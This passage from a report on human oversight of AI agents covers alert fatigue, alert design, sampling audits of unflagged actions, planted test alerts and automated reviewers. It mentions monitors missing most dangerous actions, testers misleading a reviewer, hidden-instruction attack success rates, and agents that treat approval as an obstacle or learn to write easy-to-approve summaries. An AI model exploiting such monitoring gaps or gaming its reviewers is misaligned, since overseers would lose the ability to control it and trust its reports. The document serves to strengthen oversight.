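Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people. These measures reduce how many alerts each person handles in a row, but not the total number. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

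Neither paper shows that rotation helps people catch more dangerous actions. It should help if attention falls during a shift, but not if people miss dangerous actions because those actions are rare. Shorter shifts also cost more, because cutting the reading day from six hours to four would raise the number of engineers needed for 408 alerts from four to about five.

Handovers can cause people to miss patterns that span two shifts. One engineer may see three orders of $4,500 before lunch and another may see three more afterwards, without either noticing the total. Companies can test for this by comparing how well people recognise planted alerts just after a handover and at other times.

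### What a usable alert contains

Jarmak argues that a flag needs a named owner, supporting evidence, a set of possible verdicts, a clear statement of what is paused, and an event that resumes the work. Otherwise it can sit unread or leave the agent suspended indefinitely. With the event itself, the rule and a deadline added, the retailer's alert about bank details might look like this:

| Part | Example |
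|---|---|
| Event | At 2:10 p.m., the purchasing agent changed a supplier's account number |
| Rule it met | An email led to a change of bank details |
| Evidence | The email, both account numbers, and a link to the trajectory |
| What is paused | Payments to this supplier; the agent may continue with other orders |
| Choices | Keep the new number, restore the old one, or stop the agent |
| Deadline | 5:30 p.m.; if nobody answers, the payment stays on hold |
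| Owner | The finance manager on duty, who can release the payment |

The pause should stop the disputed action, because a rejection may otherwise arrive too late. It should not stop every agent, or one doubtful email would hold up the whole business. The approval should cover only the account number that the manager checked, so that it expires if the agent changes the number again.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much evidence to show. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe:

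| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

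Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is unclear whether organising it also helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Volunteers who see a danger in half of the requests are also likely to be more alert than someone who sees one in every 50 requests.

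It is less clear whether an alert should recommend a decision. Jarmak's messages do, because this makes them quicker to answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the system's proposal, since people tend to settle on whatever it proposes. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 people in which forcing participants to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings. A company could hide the recommendation until the overseer has chosen, but only for the most serious alerts.

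### Auditing events that raised no alert

Overseers can't learn from alerts what the monitor missed. For that, someone has to read a random sample of the silent events. Suppose an auditor reads 300 of the 99,592 actions that raised no alert in a day and finds nothing dangerous. If a share p of the silent actions were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

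p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of the bound. A bound of 1% allows for about 1,000 dangerous actions a day among the unflagged ones, while the monitor in this example catches about eight. The clean audit therefore can't rule out that the monitor misses 99% of dangerous actions. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 unflagged actions without finding a dangerous one, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

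Sampling by risk makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose 2,000 of the silent actions involve payments, passwords, deletions or logs, or scored just below the threshold. If reviewers check 300 actions from this group and find nothing dangerous, the group probably contains no more than about 20 dangerous actions. This is still a loose bound, but it covers the actions that could do the most harm.

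It doesn't cover the other 97,592 actions, so the auditor should keep some reviews for them. Suppose 250 reviews of the risky group find two dangerous actions and 50 reviews of the rest find none. The estimate for the risky group is 2/250 × 2,000, or 16 a day. Applying the raw rate of 2 in 300 to all the silent actions would give 664 a day, which is unreliable because the auditor deliberately chose mostly risky actions to review. Jarmak makes the same point about weighting and adds that the sample should include both easy cases and ones the monitor is likely to get wrong.

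### Planting test alerts

A planted alert describes a dangerous action that never happened, or one that took place safely in a test system. The company records whether the overseer recognises it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes between how careful people feel, what they check, and whether they fix a planted defect. The same distinction helps explain why the engineer made the wrong decision. If she never opened the trajectory, the problem is probably attention or time. If she read it closely, she needs better evidence or training.

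Small tests give only rough estimates. For example, an engineer who recognises 15 of 20 planted alerts could have a true rate from about 50% to 90%. Frequent tests also make dangerous-looking alerts more common, so people may do better on them than they would in normal work. And an overseer who expects tests might dismiss a real attack as one. The company should therefore count a planted alert as caught only if the overseer responds as they should to a real one, and reveal each test before anyone shuts down a live system.

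Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work to improve their scores instead of their judgement. Using the results to adjust workloads and keeping them out of performance reviews would reduce both problems.

The company also has to test whether a human decision takes effect. Jarmak audited a personal approval queue and found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so an agent's action could bypass that decision. Jarmak recommends sending a real rejection through the system to see whether the action stops.

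### Does agent design weaken overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow and ask for repeated approvals, which encourages quick, habitual decisions. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation", in which operators have to step in during the hardest cases with little recent practice.

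The paper also raises the possibility that the damage feeds back into the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired reviewers may train agents to write confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which would make later approvals even less careful. Much of the paper's evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how quickly people who oversee agents lose theirs.

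They argue that better explanations and logs help but won't solve the problem, because a tired person may not read a better explanation, and no screen design can fix excessive hours or a bonus for fast approvals. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that the companies building and deploying agents must share responsibility for oversight with users.

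Trębacz and colleagues argue that a model should handle routine review, because constant prompts push users to switch off safeguards, write broad allow-rules, or approve commands they don't understand. For example, one settings file at OpenAI always allowed a command that launches another agent without the usual restrictions. They also argue that the reviewer should be separate from the agent doing the task, because an agent trained to finish a task has a reason to treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to judge the action.

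In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of attacks through hidden instructions in three serious categories. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, hidden-instruction attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the comparison still suggests that a reviewing model stops many attacks but not all.

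The two sides agree that human attention is scarce, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement. They differ more over how automation affects the remaining overseers. Handing routine cases to a model gives overseers less practice, but clicking through hundreds of harmless requests probably teaches them little. Regularly doing the underlying work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, seems a better way to maintain their skills.

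### Does triage hide the decision?

A more serious objection is that triage lets a model decide which alerts matter while nobody is watching. An engineer who receives 12 alerts instead of 408 may feel well informed, but the model has closed the other 396, and Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to detect an agent that hides its intentions.

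If one engineer can read 120 alerts a day, she would have left 288 of the 408 unread even without triage. This justifies using triage to order the queue, but not to delete the lowest-ranked alerts.

Another reply is that a company can test a model's decisions more thoroughly than a person's, by rerunning old cases after each change and looking for inconsistency. Gomes and McPeak did this with 6,122 labelled actions from normal work, and added artificial cases because the worst events were too rare. When repeated runs of the same case gave mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, they usually found that the instructions were unclear. But such tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

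The company can also audit closed alerts, which are far fewer than silent events but would still number about 2,000 in a five-day week. If a random sample of 300 contained no dangerous alerts, the full set could still include about 20, and the monitor flags only about 40 real dangers a week. The objection is therefore strongest for rare, severe events. Those should go straight from the trigger list to a person, and no model should be able to close them.

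### Measures to track

- Alert load: alerts per person per hour, including the busiest hour, and how many go unread.
- Precision for each trigger and tier, because an overall average can hide one useless trigger.
- Recognition: the share of planted alerts that people recognise, early and late in a shift.
- Response time: how long it takes to stop a dangerous action, and how often the decision comes after the deadline.
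- Missed dangers: the estimated number among silent events and closed alerts, by risk group, with an upper bound.
- Signs of habit: review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for more complex cases.
- Refusals and bypasses: what agents do after a block, and how often people switch off the checks.
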